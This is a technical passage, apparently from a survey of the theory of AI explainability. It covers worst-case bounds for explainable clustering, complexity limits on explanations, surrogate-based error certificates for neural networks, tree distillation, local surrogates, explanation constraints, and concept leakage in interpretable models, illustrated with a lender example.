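|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| E | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| F | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The best clustering puts A, B and C in one group, with its centre at (1, 1, 1), and D, E and F in the other, with its centre at (−1, −1, −1). Each customer differs from its group's centre by 1, so the k-medians cost is 6.

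A tree with two end points has only one question. If the lender asks whether income is low, E and F form one group at a cost of 2. The other four customers form the second group, which D fits poorly. That group costs 2 for income, 3 for savings and 3 for time in job, so the two groups cost 10 in total. The example is symmetrical, so no other question gives a lower total, and the ratio is 10/6, or about 1.67. In larger versions with more features, the ratio gets close to 2. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that for two groups the ratio is never higher than 2 for k-medians or 4 for k-means.

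Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, prove that for k groups the price under k-medians is at most

1 + H_(k−1), where H_(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1).

This upper bound is 2 for two groups, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred. They also construct data sets where every threshold tree has an objective value of at least (1 − o(1)) ln k times the optimum, where o(1) tends to zero as k grows. The upper and lower bounds therefore grow at the same rate.

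A simple method achieves the upper bound. It starts with the centres of an ordinary clustering and repeatedly picks a random feature and threshold, using the split only if it separates centres that are still grouped together, until every centre has its own leaf. In the worst case, a customer is at distance 1 from the nearest centre and at a much larger distance D from each of the other k − 1 centres, which all lie along different features. A random split separates a centre from the customer with probability proportional to the distance between them. While j distant centres remain, the nearest centre is therefore the next one separated from the customer with probability 1/(jD + 1), or roughly 1/(jD).

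Adding these probabilities for every j from 1 to k − 1 gives about H_(k−1)/D. If the customer loses the nearest centre, its new one is at distance D, so the expected distance is about 1 + H_(k−1). Several groups had already proved the bound for centres along separate features. Gupta and colleagues showed that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

The price of explainability is higher for k-means, because squaring gives long distances much more weight. It grows at least in proportion to k, and Gupta and colleagues prove an upper bound of the order of k ln ln k. *SpEx* (2025) still reports that bound, leaving a gap of only a factor of ln ln k. These bounds are for the worst case, but Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often have good explainable clusterings.

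In clustering, too, a tree with high fidelity can be a poor one. Dasgupta and colleagues consider two tight groups of 500 points each, plus two outliers that are close to each other but very far from everything else. The best three clusters are the two tight groups and the pair of outliers. When the standard tree algorithm ID3 is trained to reproduce these clusters, its first split separates the two large groups but also separates the outliers. With only three leaves, it then has to put one outlier in a leaf with 500 distant points. The tree agrees with the best clustering on 1,001 of 1,002 points, but its clustering loss grows without limit as the outliers move further away. Another tree with three leaves avoids this by first splitting the outliers from the rest.

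A threshold tree with k leaves may also be deep. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with k points, where one point is 0 on every feature and each of the others is 1 on a different feature. A tree needs k − 1 levels to put each point in its own cluster, which gives zero error. Any shallower tree has some error, so the ratio of its error to the best possible is infinite. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) cites a proof by Deng and colleagues that depth reduction is impossible for both kinds of clustering.

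Allowing more than k end points improves the worst-case guarantees. According to *SpEx*, one extended kind of tree can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though arguably less explainably. As in Bressan and colleagues' theorem, the result depends on which questions count as simple.

### Explanations shorter than the model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, looks for limits that don't depend on a particular kind of tree. He measures the complexity of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. His complexity gap theorem states that if an explanation g satisfies

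K(g) < K(f) − c,

where the constant c depends only on the language, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

To prove the theorem, suppose g agreed with f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) would be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. The theorem is therefore almost a restatement of the definition, and it holds even without the constant. But it does rule out an explanation that is shorter than every exact description of the model and still right about every input.

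A small decision tree can agree with a complex classifier on almost every input even when an exact description of the classifier is much longer than the tree. Suppose a lender's black box makes the same decisions as a tree of depth three, except on 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, chosen at random, where it makes the opposite decision. Describing the tree takes 39 bits, and listing the exceptions takes about 11,500 more. The tree is therefore nearly 300 times shorter than the exact description, yet it agrees with the black box on 99.9% of the possible sets of answers. If no real applicant ever gives one of the exceptional sets, the tree's fidelity is 100%.

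Rao derives a lower bound on the error, but only for the worst case over all inputs. For yes/no decisions, a single disagreement already makes that error as large as possible. He also claims that any explanation with K(g) < K(f) must have an average error above zero. The lender's example contradicts this when the exceptions never occur, because the average error is then zero.

K(f) can be small even when the model is large. A network with a billion weights that refuses exactly those applicants who missed a payment has a very small K(f), because a one-line program could make the same decisions. No general method can compute K(f), so the lender usually couldn't tell whether the theorem applied to a proposed explanation.

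Rao does address how often an explanation and the black box differ for random functions, where a coin toss decides the output for each set of n yes/no answers. He claims that almost every such function differs from every explanation of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits on at least a quarter of inputs. This is wrong for the longest explanations, because listing the outputs for 60% of the inputs and guessing the rest takes about 0.6 · 2ⁿ bits and errs on about 20% of inputs. Rao's argument does work for explanations of up to about 0.18 · 2ⁿ bits, or roughly 189,000 bits for the lender's 20 features. Most possible black boxes therefore have no short, accurate explanation, but a model that has learned a regular pattern is not a typical random function.

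Rao concludes that no regulation can allow unrestricted AI capabilities and also require explanations that are understandable and almost free of error. If "unrestricted" includes models that behave like random tables, the result for random functions supports this conclusion. The complexity gap theorem doesn't, because an error on one input in a million is negligible for most purposes. A regulator would have to examine a particular lender's model to find out whether it has a short and accurate explanation.

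## Certifying a complex model through simpler ones

If a black box behaves much like a small decision tree, the tree's generalisation bound also limits the black box's risk. Let f be the lender's black box and g a surrogate for it. Whenever f is wrong about an applicant, either g is wrong too or the two models disagree, so

R(f) ≤ R(g) + P[f(x) ≠ g(x)].

If g is a tree of depth three, the finite-class bound covers the first term. The second term is one minus the surrogate's fidelity, which the lender can estimate from new applications without knowing their outcomes.

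### A certificate for the lender's black box

Suppose the tree errs on 10% of the lender's 10,000 files and disagrees with the black box on 150 of 5,000 fresh applications, or 3%. To be 95% confident overall, the lender can allow a failure probability of 2.5% for each term. The finite-class bound then adds 3.9 percentage points to the tree's training error, so the tree's risk is at most 13.9%. Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.9 points to the observed disagreement, so the true disagreement rate is at most 4.9%. The black box's risk is therefore at most the sum of these limits, 18.8%.

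This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the black box. The lender can train both models on the same 10,000 files, because the finite-class bound holds for whichever tree it chooses. But it must choose both models before looking at the fresh applications. If it picks the tree that agrees best with the black box on those 5,000 applications, the margin on the disagreement must cover every possible tree, which raises it from 1.9 points to 5.5. For the same 3% disagreement, the certificate then rises to 22.4%.

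If a recession changed who applies, the lender could quickly remeasure the disagreement, but the tree's 10% error would still be based on borrowers from before the recession.

A lender that knows the outcomes of 5,000 fresh loans doesn't need a surrogate. If the black box errs on 9% of them, Hoeffding's inequality alone bounds its risk at 10.7%. The surrogate helps when the lender has used all its old loan files for training and has no new outcomes yet.

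The certificate is loose partly because it counts every disagreement as a mistake by the black box. With two possible outcomes, exactly one of the models is right when they disagree. If the black box is right in two-thirds of the disagreements, its risk is one point lower than the tree's, rather than three points higher as in the certificate's worst case. A black box that never erred would disagree with the tree exactly where the tree is wrong, so the upper bound on its risk would be twice the tree's risk.

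The black box's certificate is the tree's certificate plus a limit on disagreement, so it can never be tighter than the tree's. A lender that wants the lowest guaranteed error should use the tree. The inequality also holds with f and g exchanged, so the tree's risk exceeds the black box's by no more than the disagreement rate. Given 150 disagreements in 5,000 applications, an exact calculation limits this excess to 3.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. A readable surrogate that gives the black box a good certificate could therefore also replace it with at most a small, known increase in error. Whether the lender should accept that increase depends on the stakes, since 3.4 points means up to 3,400 more errors in every 100,000 decisions.

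### Certificates for neural networks

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use the inequality to certify neural networks. Instead of Hoeffding's inequality, they use the exact binomial distribution. If the models disagree on k of m unlabelled cases, the limit is the largest disagreement rate p for which

P[at most k disagreements in m cases] ≥ δ.

For the lender, this lowers the limit on disagreement from 4.9% to 3.5%, and the black box's certificate from 18.8% to 17.4%.

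The first networks they certified classify images. One was a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the other was ResNet18, a larger network, for CIFAR-10. Each surrogate needed a generalisation bound of its own, and Bazinet and colleagues tried several ways of getting one:

- They trained a surrogate on a random subset of the training images and tested it on the rest.
- They used Pick-To-Learn, an algorithm that selects a set of training images and learns only from those, so that a sample compression bound applies.
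- They trained a network on part of the data, then learned a small adjustment to it on the rest and compressed the adjustment to 30 or 40 bytes. An Occam bound then counts only the bytes of the adjustment.
- They trained a network whose weights are random draws from a learned distribution, so that a PAC-Bayes bound applies.

The table gives the resulting limits on the target networks' error, averaged over five runs. Each limit holds with 99% confidence.

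| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Compressed adjustment | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Random weights | 4.8% | 28.1% |

The target networks had test errors of 0.5% on MNIST and 5.8% on CIFAR-10, so all the certificates are loose. They are still far tighter than the two earlier bounds for unmodified networks that Bazinet and colleagues compared them with. One gave 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, about as high as the error of random guessing. The other, based on the size of the weights, exceeded 100% by a factor of millions or more.

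The CIFAR-10 results show how counting every disagreement against the target loosens its certificate. The surrogate with the compressed adjustment had a test error of 15.0% and a bound of 20.2%. Disagreement added another 14.9 points, although the target was much more accurate than the surrogate. The target must have been right and the surrogate wrong on at least roughly 9% of images, yet the certificate still counts those images against the target.

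The tightest certificates rely on ordinary testing, because the surrogate trained on a random subset gets its guarantee from labelled images it never saw. The calculation uses no measure of capacity. Unlike a direct test of the target, this method lets the target learn from those images too. The "unlabelled" images in these experiments had labels, which the method ignored. If Bazinet and colleagues had used the labels of their roughly 9,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to test the target directly, and it had erred on them at its usual rate, the test would have certified an error of about 6.5%.

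The method is therefore for settings where labels are hard to obtain and unlabelled cases are easy to obtain, though it doesn't need many unlabelled cases. When Bazinet and colleagues varied the number of unlabelled digits from 108 to 10,800, the bound was erratic below 1,000 and improved only slightly beyond that. They recommend using between 1,000 and 2,000.

These surrogates are all neural networks, and none is readable. Bazinet and colleagues generally recommend giving the surrogate the same architecture as the target, because such networks tend to disagree very little. The adjustment is only 30 bytes, but it is useless without the network it adjusts. The theorem requires only that the surrogate have a good bound and agree with the target. A shallow tree easily meets the first requirement, but it can meet the second only if a simple model can closely approximate the target.

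Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that they had trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Here the surrogates learned to copy the targets on the unlabelled reviews, so the length of a surrogate's description counts twice, in its own bound and in the limit on disagreement. The lender's tree likewise needed a wider margin when the lender chose it for its agreement. The surrogates had error bounds of 14.4% and 25.1%. The bounds for the targets were higher but still below 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

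The limit on disagreement can help even when neither model has a useful bound of its own. Bazinet and colleagues stored each weight of both language models in 4 bits to save memory and time. The compressed models were still too large for a generalisation bound, but the best one's error was provably within about two percentage points of the original's. A lender could use the same test before replacing its black box with a readable model.

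They acknowledge that a certificate can be no better than the surrogate's guarantee, and that a suitable surrogate for a very complex model may be hard to find. The surrogates that gave the tightest certificates were also not trained to agree with the target, so the user cannot control how much they disagree with it.

### Extracting a tree from a network

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies how much data and computing time it takes to find a close surrogate. In ordinary learning, the algorithm sees only examples and their labels. In distillation, it also receives the black box itself, including its weights, so the only unknown is the distribution of applicants. A class F of complex models is distillable into a class G of simpler ones with n examples if, for every f in F and every distribution, the algorithm finds a g in G such that

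P[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ.

His main result on data concerns perfect distillation, where enough examples would always allow the lender to imitate any model in F as closely as it likes. If F and G are finite or countable, a number of examples on the order of

ln(1/δ)/ε

is enough. This number doesn't depend on how many models either class contains.

For example, suppose the black box again refuses everyone who has ever missed a payment, and each surrogate refuses applicants who have missed between 1 and n payments. The lender can set n to the highest number of missed payments in a sample of applications. The surrogate will disagree with the black box for more than 1% of applicants only if the sample contains none of the 1% with the most missed payments. With 300 applications, the probability of that is below 5%. This bound holds even though n can take infinitely many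 values, because the lender already knows what the surrogate should output for every applicant.

If the lender's black box computes exactly a tree of depth three on 20 yes/no features, the lender can find that tree without any applications by running the black box on all 1,048,576 possible sets of answers and searching for the tree that matches. With 100 features, there are too many sets of answers to try, and the difficulty becomes computational. Boix-Adserà notes that finding the tree is NP-hard for an algorithm that can only run the black box and observe its outputs.

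He avoids this obstacle by looking inside the network. Let φ(x) be the network's activations, the list of numbers that its internal units produce for applicant x. He assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which here means that the activations encode every partial path through the hidden tree in a simple way. For a path such as "missed a payment and rents", there must be a list of weights w, of length at most τ, such that

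w · φ(x) = 1 if x follows the path, and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm starts with single answers, such as "rents", and tests whether the activations encode each one by fitting a linear formula to them. It discards the answers that fail, adds one more answer to each of the others, and tests the resulting combinations, repeating this until it reaches the full depth of the tree. Boix-Adserà proves that activations of limited size can encode only a limited number of these combinations, so the list of candidates stays manageable. The algorithm then assembles the surviving combinations into the tree that agrees best with the network.

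The number of applications it needs grows polynomially with the size of the tree and with 1/ε, but only logarithmically with the number of features. Its computing time grows polynomially with the number of features but, in general, exponentially with the depth of the tree. Known methods for learning trees from labelled examples are slower and may return a much larger tree than necessary.

In 2024 experiments, Boix-Adserà trained networks to reproduce random trees with 100 features and then tried to recover the trees from the networks. The most thorough search produced trees that were correct on practically all inputs for all 15 trees of depth two to four and for four of the five trees of depth five. The remaining one was 97% correct. For depth five, the search tested only about 0.02% of the possible combinations of answers.

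A small tree had generated the data these networks learned from, so there was a small tree to find. The theorem also assumes that a small tree matches the network, which may not be true of a network trained on real borrowers. If no tree matches, the lender can only look for the closest one. Boix-Adserà points out that this task, agnostic distillation, can require far more data, and that for some classes no finite amount is enough. Trees of depth three are a finite class, so the finite-class bound still applies. With 100,000 unlabelled applications, the margin on disagreement is 1.2 points, even if the lender uses those same applications to choose the tree.

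He also cites research showing that it takes a lot of data for repeated distillation on new samples to produce the same surrogate each time. The certificate doesn't require the same surrogate, because any tree that agrees with the black box is sufficient. But an applicant who wants a reason might get a different one from each tree.

### A separate surrogate for each applicant

When no single tree is close enough to the black box, the lender can use many local surrogates, each of which only has to imitate it for similar applicants. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) proves bounds for this case. Suppose the black box f predicts the lender's profit on a loan from exact amounts such as income and debt, and both predictions and profits lie between −B and B. For every point x′, the explanation method supplies a simple function g_x′, such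 as a linear formula. A distribution N_x determines which points count as near x.

Researchers usually judge local surrogates by neighbourhood fidelity. They pick a real applicant, build the surrogate for that applicant and test it on artificial points nearby. Li and colleagues reverse the roles. Their mirrored neighbourhood fidelity picks a real applicant x and a nearby point x′, and tests how well the surrogate built for x′ predicts the black box's output for x:

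MNF(f, g) = E[ (f(x) − g_x′(x))² ], with x drawn from the applicants and x′ from N_x.

Despite its name, this is an error, so lower values are better.

The reversal matters because artificial points can be unrealistic. Let x₁ be an applicant's income relative to the average, and let x₂ be the difference between two copies of the same form, which is zero for every real applicant. Suppose the black box computes

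f(x) = x₁ − 10·x₁x₂².

For real applicants, this equals x₁, so profit rises with income. But if the lender fits a linear surrogate to artificial points scattered around the average applicant with a variance of 1 in each direction, the coefficient of income is −9, because the surrogate has fitted the black box's behaviour on applications that nobody will submit. A surrogate that minimises mirrored neighbourhood fidelity is fitted only to real applicants and gets the correct coefficient, 1.

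### The disjointedness factor

To bound the black box's error, Li and colleagues need to know the capacity of the whole collection of surrogates. If the lender divided its applicants into K groups of equal size and fitted a linear formula to each, every formula would have m/K examples, and the Rademacher complexity of the collection would be on the order of √(K/m). But a local explanation method can have a different formula at every point, so K would be infinite.

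Neighbouring formulas have to fit many of the same applicants, however, so they aren't free to vary independently. Li and colleagues measure this overlap with the disjointedness factor

ρ = ∫ √( (1/m) Σ pᵢ(x′)² ) dx′,

where pᵢ is the density of the neighbourhood around the ith training example. If all the neighbourhoods are identical, ρ is 1. If no two of them overlap, ρ is √m, which is 100 for the lender's 10,000 files. In a simple case where every neighbourhood covers the same fraction q of the applicants evenly, ρ is 1/√q. Neighbourhoods that each cover 1% of applicants therefore give a ρ of 10, as if there were 100 separate groups.

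Their first theorem bounds the error of the black box. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f and every g,

E[(f(x) − y)²] ≤ 4·T + 2·MNF + 4·MNF_S + 16Bρ·Rad·(ln m + 1) + 2√( ln(1/δ)/m ).

Here T is the black box's average squared error on the training data, MNF_S is the mirrored neighbourhood fidelity on the training data, and Rad is a slightly adjusted Rademacher complexity of the simple functions.

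The proof resembles the argument for a single surrogate. For any three numbers,

(f − y)² ≤ 2(f − g)² + 2(g − y)².

On new applicants, the first term on the right gives twice the mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, and the second gives twice the surrogates' error in predicting profit. A Rademacher bound replaces the surrogates' error on new applicants with their training error plus a capacity term. Applying the inequality again replaces the surrogates' training error with the black box's training error. Each use of the inequality doubles the errors, so the bound is at least four times the black box's training error, even with unlimited data and perfect surrogates.

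The second theorem concerns the explanations. LIME can create as many artificial points as it likes around an applicant and label them with the black box, so it can avoid overfitting by drawing enough points. Other methods, such as MAPLE, fit all their local surrogates to one limited set of real cases, and those surrogates may fail on new cases. If the black box was finished before anyone drew this set of m cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every g satisfies

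MNF ≤ MNF_S + 8Bρ·Rad·ln m + √( ln(1/δ)/m ).

Li and colleagues point out that this result applies only indirectly to MAPLE, which minimises a different error. They also describe a method that minimises MNF_S directly by fitting a weighted linear regression at each point. Even with this method, the theorem covers only the average over all explanations, so an individual applicant may still receive a bad one.

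### Wide and narrow neighbourhoods

Both bounds depend on the width of the neighbourhoods. In a narrow neighbourhood, a linear formula can approximate the black box closely, which keeps the fidelity terms small. But narrow neighbourhoods overlap little, so ρ is large. Wide neighbourhoods make ρ small, but a linear formula may no longer fit. Rad typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so if ρ reaches √m, their product doesn't shrink as the data increase.

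A black box gets a better generalisation guarantee if simple functions can approximate it over wide neighbourhoods. In this limited sense, Li and colleagues link being easy to explain with generalising well. The bound also suggests that practitioners shouldn't make neighbourhoods too narrow when producing explanations, because each surrogate would then depend on very few cases.

Li and colleagues tested this in 2020 on several regression data sets from the public UCI archive. They trained neural networks and explained them with local linear surrogates, varying the width of the neighbourhoods. At suitable widths, ρ grew roughly as m^0.2, well below the worst case of m^0.5, and the surrogates still fitted well. The surrogates fitted the cases used to build them better than new cases, but on most data sets this gap narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened, as the theory had predicted. Error on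 the cases used to build them rose steadily with width, while error on new cases fell over part of the range.

The numbers are much less encouraging as a guarantee. If ρ is m^0.2 and Rad is 1/√m, the capacity term is proportional to

m^(−0.3) · ln m.

Leaving out the constants, this is about 0.58 at m = 10,000 and still 0.22 at a million. If B is 1, no squared error can be larger than 4, but the full capacity term in the first theorem is about 10 for 10,000 examples. It falls below 4 only at around 800,000 examples and reaches 0.1 at about 1.7 trillion. The bound explains why wider neighbourhoods help, but it can't certify a lender's model. A single surrogate with measured disagreement gave the same lender a limit of 17.4% on the error of a yes/no classifier.

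### Too many features for local surrogates

Li and colleagues warn that neighbourhoods may hardly overlap when the data have many dimensions, as images do. Suppose each of an applicant's features is spread evenly over a range, and a neighbourhood spans half of each feature's range. With one feature, the neighbourhood covers half the applicants. With ten features, it covers about 0.1%, and ρ is about 32. With twenty, it covers one in a million, so the neighbourhoods of 10,000 applicants are almost entirely separate and ρ is close to its maximum of 100.

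If the lender widened the neighbourhoods to compensate, the surrogates would hardly be local. With twenty features, a neighbourhood must extend over 79% of the range of every feature to cover even 1% of applicants. The problem is less severe when features are correlated, as real ones often are, because the applicants then occupy a smaller part of the space.

Unusual applicants are a problem even when there are few features. A surrogate that minimises mirrored neighbourhood fidelity gives more weight to regions with many real cases. If few people resemble an applicant, the explanation may mostly describe how the black box treats more typical people. Li and colleagues note that this could matter a great deal in fields such as medical diagnosis, where rare cases can have the highest stakes.

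### Agreement without faithfulness

A surrogate can match the black box's outputs and still be unfaithful, like the one that used renting instead of missed payments. Li and colleagues extend their own example to show that their measure can't detect this. Suppose there is a third feature, x₃, the income in the applicant's tax records, which always equals the stated income x₁. For real applicants, the surrogates

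x₁, x₃ and 2x₃ − x₁

all match the black box perfectly, so they have the same mirrored neighbourhood fidelity. Only the first reflects what the black box uses. The last suggests that a higher stated income lowers the expected profit.

Testing on artificial points would reveal that x₃ has no effect, because the artificial points break the link between the two incomes. But it would also bring back the coefficient of −9 for stated income. The lender has to choose between surrogates that are accurate for real applicants and surrogates that reflect the black box's behaviour on unrealistic ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't meant to identify what a model uses to make decisions.

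Boix-Adserà's method comes closer to faithfulness because it uses the network's activations as well as its outputs. If the activations encode every partial path of the extracted tree, that is some evidence that the network follows the same steps. However, the activations could encode these paths even if the network computes its decision in some other way.

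## Building the explanation into training

A surrogate explains a black box that already exists. The lender can instead build the explanation into the model during training. It can restrict how predictions respond to each feature, compute them from concepts that people have named, or base each one only on the features reported as its explanation.

### Constraints from an expert

Suppose an expert at the lender knows before training that debt should lower the predicted profit on a loan about as much as income raises it. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) work out how much such knowledge can help. Their main example is a constraint on the gradient, the list of rates at which a prediction changes as each feature changes. The expert states which gradients are acceptable for an applicant x, and φ(h, x) measures how badly a model h violates this requirement.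 The lender then picks the model with the lowest training error among those whose average violation is at most τ.

Take a linear formula with two features,

h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, both measured from their averages and put on a common scale. The gradient is the pair of weights w = (w₁, w₂), which is the same for every applicant. The length of w is at most B, and the expert requires w to point within an angle τ of the direction (1, −1).

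To find the Rademacher complexity, let v be the sum of the applicants' feature pairs, each multiplied by its random sign σᵢ. A formula's score for matching the signs is then w·v/n, where n is the number of labelled loans. Without the expert, the best w points straight along v and scores B|v|/n. With the constraint, w often can't point that way. If θ is the angle between v and the expert's direction, the best score falls to B|v|f/n, where

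- f = 1 if θ is at most τ,
- f = cos(θ − τ) if θ is between τ and 90° + τ,
- f = 0 if θ is larger.

Pukdee and colleagues prove this formula for any number of features. If the lender's applicants are spread equally in all directions, every value of θ from 0° to 180° is equally likely, and the average of f is

(1 + τ)/π,

with τ in radians. For an angle of 10°, the expert reduces the complexity to 37% of its former value. Complexity shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the lender would otherwise need about seven times as many labelled loans to get the same reduction.

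The benefit depends on how the applicants' incomes and debts are related. If almost all applicants lie along the expert's direction, so that those with higher incomes have lower debts, f is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the complexity only halves. If income and debt rise together, v is at right angles to the expert's direction and f is sin τ, or 0.17. The expert helps most in this second case because the applicants' data contain little information about the direction the expert knows.

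With many features spread evenly over a sphere, Pukdee and colleagues' bound also shrinks by a factor close to sin τ. For a fixed number of features, their exact formula doesn't support their claim that an angle on the order of 1/√n would give a fast rate of 1/n. Even if the expert knows the direction perfectly, the lender still has to learn the length of w, and the complexity of that task shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

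### When the expert is wrong

Suppose the best weights point 40° away from the expert's direction. A lender that allows only 10° can get no closer than 30° to the best weights. If the applicants are spread equally in all directions, it loses a quarter (sin² 30°) of the variance that a linear formula could explain, however many loans it records. Widening the permitted angle to 40° removes this loss, and the complexity is still only 54% of the unconstrained value. An unsure expert can therefore state a loose constraint and keep much of the benefit.

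Pukdee and colleagues' general theorem allows for such mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model ĥ satisfies

R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2·Rad + 2√( ln(4/δ) / 2n ).

Here h* is the best model with an average violation of at most τ − ε, and Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the models with an average violation of at most τ + ε. The allowance ε is needed because the expert has annotated only k applications. If the expert is wrong, R(h*) is higher, so the bound reflects the usual trade-off between approximation error and estimation error.

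The theorem gives no guarantee if τ is smaller than ε, because no model can have a negative violation. A separate result covers τ = 0, but it assumes that some model satisfies the expert exactly and makes no errors. Pukdee and colleagues set τ to zero in most of their experiments, including those with imperfect experts.

### How many annotations the expert must make

The allowance for k annotated applications is

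ε = 2·Rad_k + √( ln(4/δ) / 2k ),

where Rad_k is the complexity of the violations that the candidate models can produce. The annotated applications don't need known outcomes.

One annotation is enough for a linear formula, because its gradient is the same everywhere, but other models need more. Suppose the expert marks, in each of 1,000 applications, the answers that shouldn't affect the decision, and the lender finds a tree of depth three whose decision on each application doesn't depend on the marked answers. The earlier bound for rules with a perfect record applies to violations as well as errors, so, with 95% confidence, the tree violates the expert's requirement for at most 3% of new applicants.

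Some constraints are nearly as hard to learn as the original task. If the expert supplies a rule of thumb and requires the model to agree with it, Rad_k is half the complexity of the candidate models, but the rule can annotate applications automatically. If the expert's requirements for different applicants follow no common pattern, the annotations can't generalise.

### Networks with constrained gradients

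For neural networks, Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound under the much stronger condition that the network's gradient is within τ of a known target network's gradient for almost every possible input. The networks have one layer of m hidden units. Each unit's output is zero on one side of a boundary and grows linearly on the other, and the final prediction is a weighted sum of these outputs.

Crossing a unit's boundary changes the gradient by an amount that depends on the unit's weight. If the target has no boundary in the same place, the unit must have a weight of at most τ. If it does, the two weights can differ by at most τ. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most

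3τmC/√n, compared with the standard bound of 2BC/√n,

where B now limits the total weight of the units and C the typical size of an input. With ten units, a total weight of 10 and τ = 0.1, the new bound is 15% of the standard one. It is an improvement only if τ is below 2B/(3m), or 0.67 in this example.

Few experts could supply such a constraint. These networks output zero when every feature is zero, so their gradients determine all their predictions. An expert who knew the target's gradient almost everywhere would already have a nearly correct model.

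In 2023, Pukdee and colleagues used less information, training small networks on synthetic data with 100 features, 20 annotated cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Their method alternates between fitting the labelled data and moving the model towards the permitted class. When labels were scarce, the method had a lower error than ordinary training or a simple penalty for violating the constraint. Networks trained with the penalty also satisfied the constraint less well on new cases. With enough labels, self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled cases, did equally well without an expert.

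The method also helped when the expert knowledge was crude. For classification tasks with YouTube and Yelp data, the constraints came from simple keyword rules, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. The method beat the alternatives in most settings. On synthetic data, its advantage shrank as the number of features grew, even though the theory for linear models predicts a larger benefit with more features.

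### Predictions that pass through concepts

A constrained network may respond correctly to income and still be unreadable. A concept bottleneck model has a more visible structure because it first predicts quantities that people have named, then predicts the outcome from those quantities alone. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, describe a model that predicts clinical findings from a knee x-ray, then grades the patient's arthritis from a weighted sum of those findings. Doctors can read the weights, but someone has to record the findings for every training case.

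Hayashi and Sawada analyse the simplest version, in which both steps are linear:

c = Vx and y = Uc.

Suppose the lender has 20 features x, five concepts c such as job security, and one outcome y, the profit on the loan. Then V contains 100 weights and U contains five. The learner is Bayesian, so it averages its predictions over all plausible weights. Its generalisation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one, and for large n the expected error is approximately

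λ/n,

where λ is called the learning coefficient. If the data can determine every weight uniquely, λ is half the number of weights.

In an ordinary linear network, which has no recorded concepts, the data can't determine U and V separately. Predictions depend only on the product UV, so doubling V and halving U leaves them all unchanged. With one outcome, UV has 20 entries, and λ is 10 however many hidden units the network has, unless all the entries are zero.

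Recorded concepts remove this freedom, because V has to reproduce them. If no concept is a weighted sum of the others, the data determine all 105 weights and λ is 52.5. In line with this, Hayashi and Sawada find that the bottleneck drastically changes the generalisation error of a linear network.

The bottleneck's error covers five concepts as well as the outcome, so its higher coefficient doesn't mean that it predicts profit less well. A fairer comparison is a multitask network, which also predicts the concepts and the outcome but doesn't use the concepts to predict the outcome. With five hidden units, it has to learn a table of 6 × 20 weights of rank five. Such tables have 5 × (6 + 20 − 5) = 105 degrees of freedom, so λ is again 52.5. Passing predictions through the concepts doesn't change the coefficient here.

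The same counting works for a partial bottleneck. Suppose the lender has recorded only two of the concepts and leaves the other three units unnamed, and the outcome depends on more than the two recorded concepts. The recorded concepts determine 40 weights. The outcome adds 20 degrees of freedom, instead of the five it adds in the full bottleneck, because the unnamed units can carry any combination of features. λ is therefore 30, which is lower than the full bottleneck's 52.5 because the model has fewer concepts to predict.

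These calculations assume that the outcome depends on the features only through the concepts. If the lender's five concepts leave out something important, such as missed payments, a bottleneck that uses only the information in those concepts has a higher approximation error than an ordinary network.

### Information that leaks through concepts

When the concepts are incomplete, training can encode the missing information in the concept scores. This is called leakage. In the version of the bottleneck that Hayashi and Sawada study, training minimises the prediction error plus γ times the concept error, so a small increase in concept error lowers the total if it reduces the prediction error enough.

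For example, suppose job security is coded as 0 or 1, and the model raises its score by 0.01 for every applicant who missed a payment. If 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants missed one, the average squared error of the concept rises by only 0.00002. A small tree in the second step can separate 1.00 from 1.01 and so identify who missed a payment. A weighted sum can do the same if another concept score measures job security without the alteration, by subtracting that score from the altered one and multiplying the difference by 100. Anyone reading the model would think its decisions depended on job security.

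Rounding each score to 0 or 1 blocks this route, but it also discards genuine uncertainty about the concepts. Leakage brings no benefit in the setting that Hayashi and Sawada analyse, because the concepts already contain all the information in the features that is relevant to the outcome. Their theory therefore does not cover incomplete concepts, for which leakage can help.

### Selectors that give away the answer

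Another kind of model outputs its evidence with each prediction. A selector picks a few features of each case, and a classifier predicts from those alone. The classifier can't depend on a feature it never receives, so the selected features look like a faithful explanation.

But the selector receives the whole case. Suppose it may reveal one of an applicant's 20 answers. It could compute the decision from all 20, then reveal the answer about renting if the decision is "default" and the answer about job history if it is "repay". After joint training, the classifier would predict default whenever it received an answer about renting, whatever that answer was. The pair could be as accurate as any black box, but the revealed answers would have nothing to do with the decision. This is the encoding problem, and it can arise because a choice among 20 answers can carry about 4.3 bits of information,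 while a yes/no decision needs only one.

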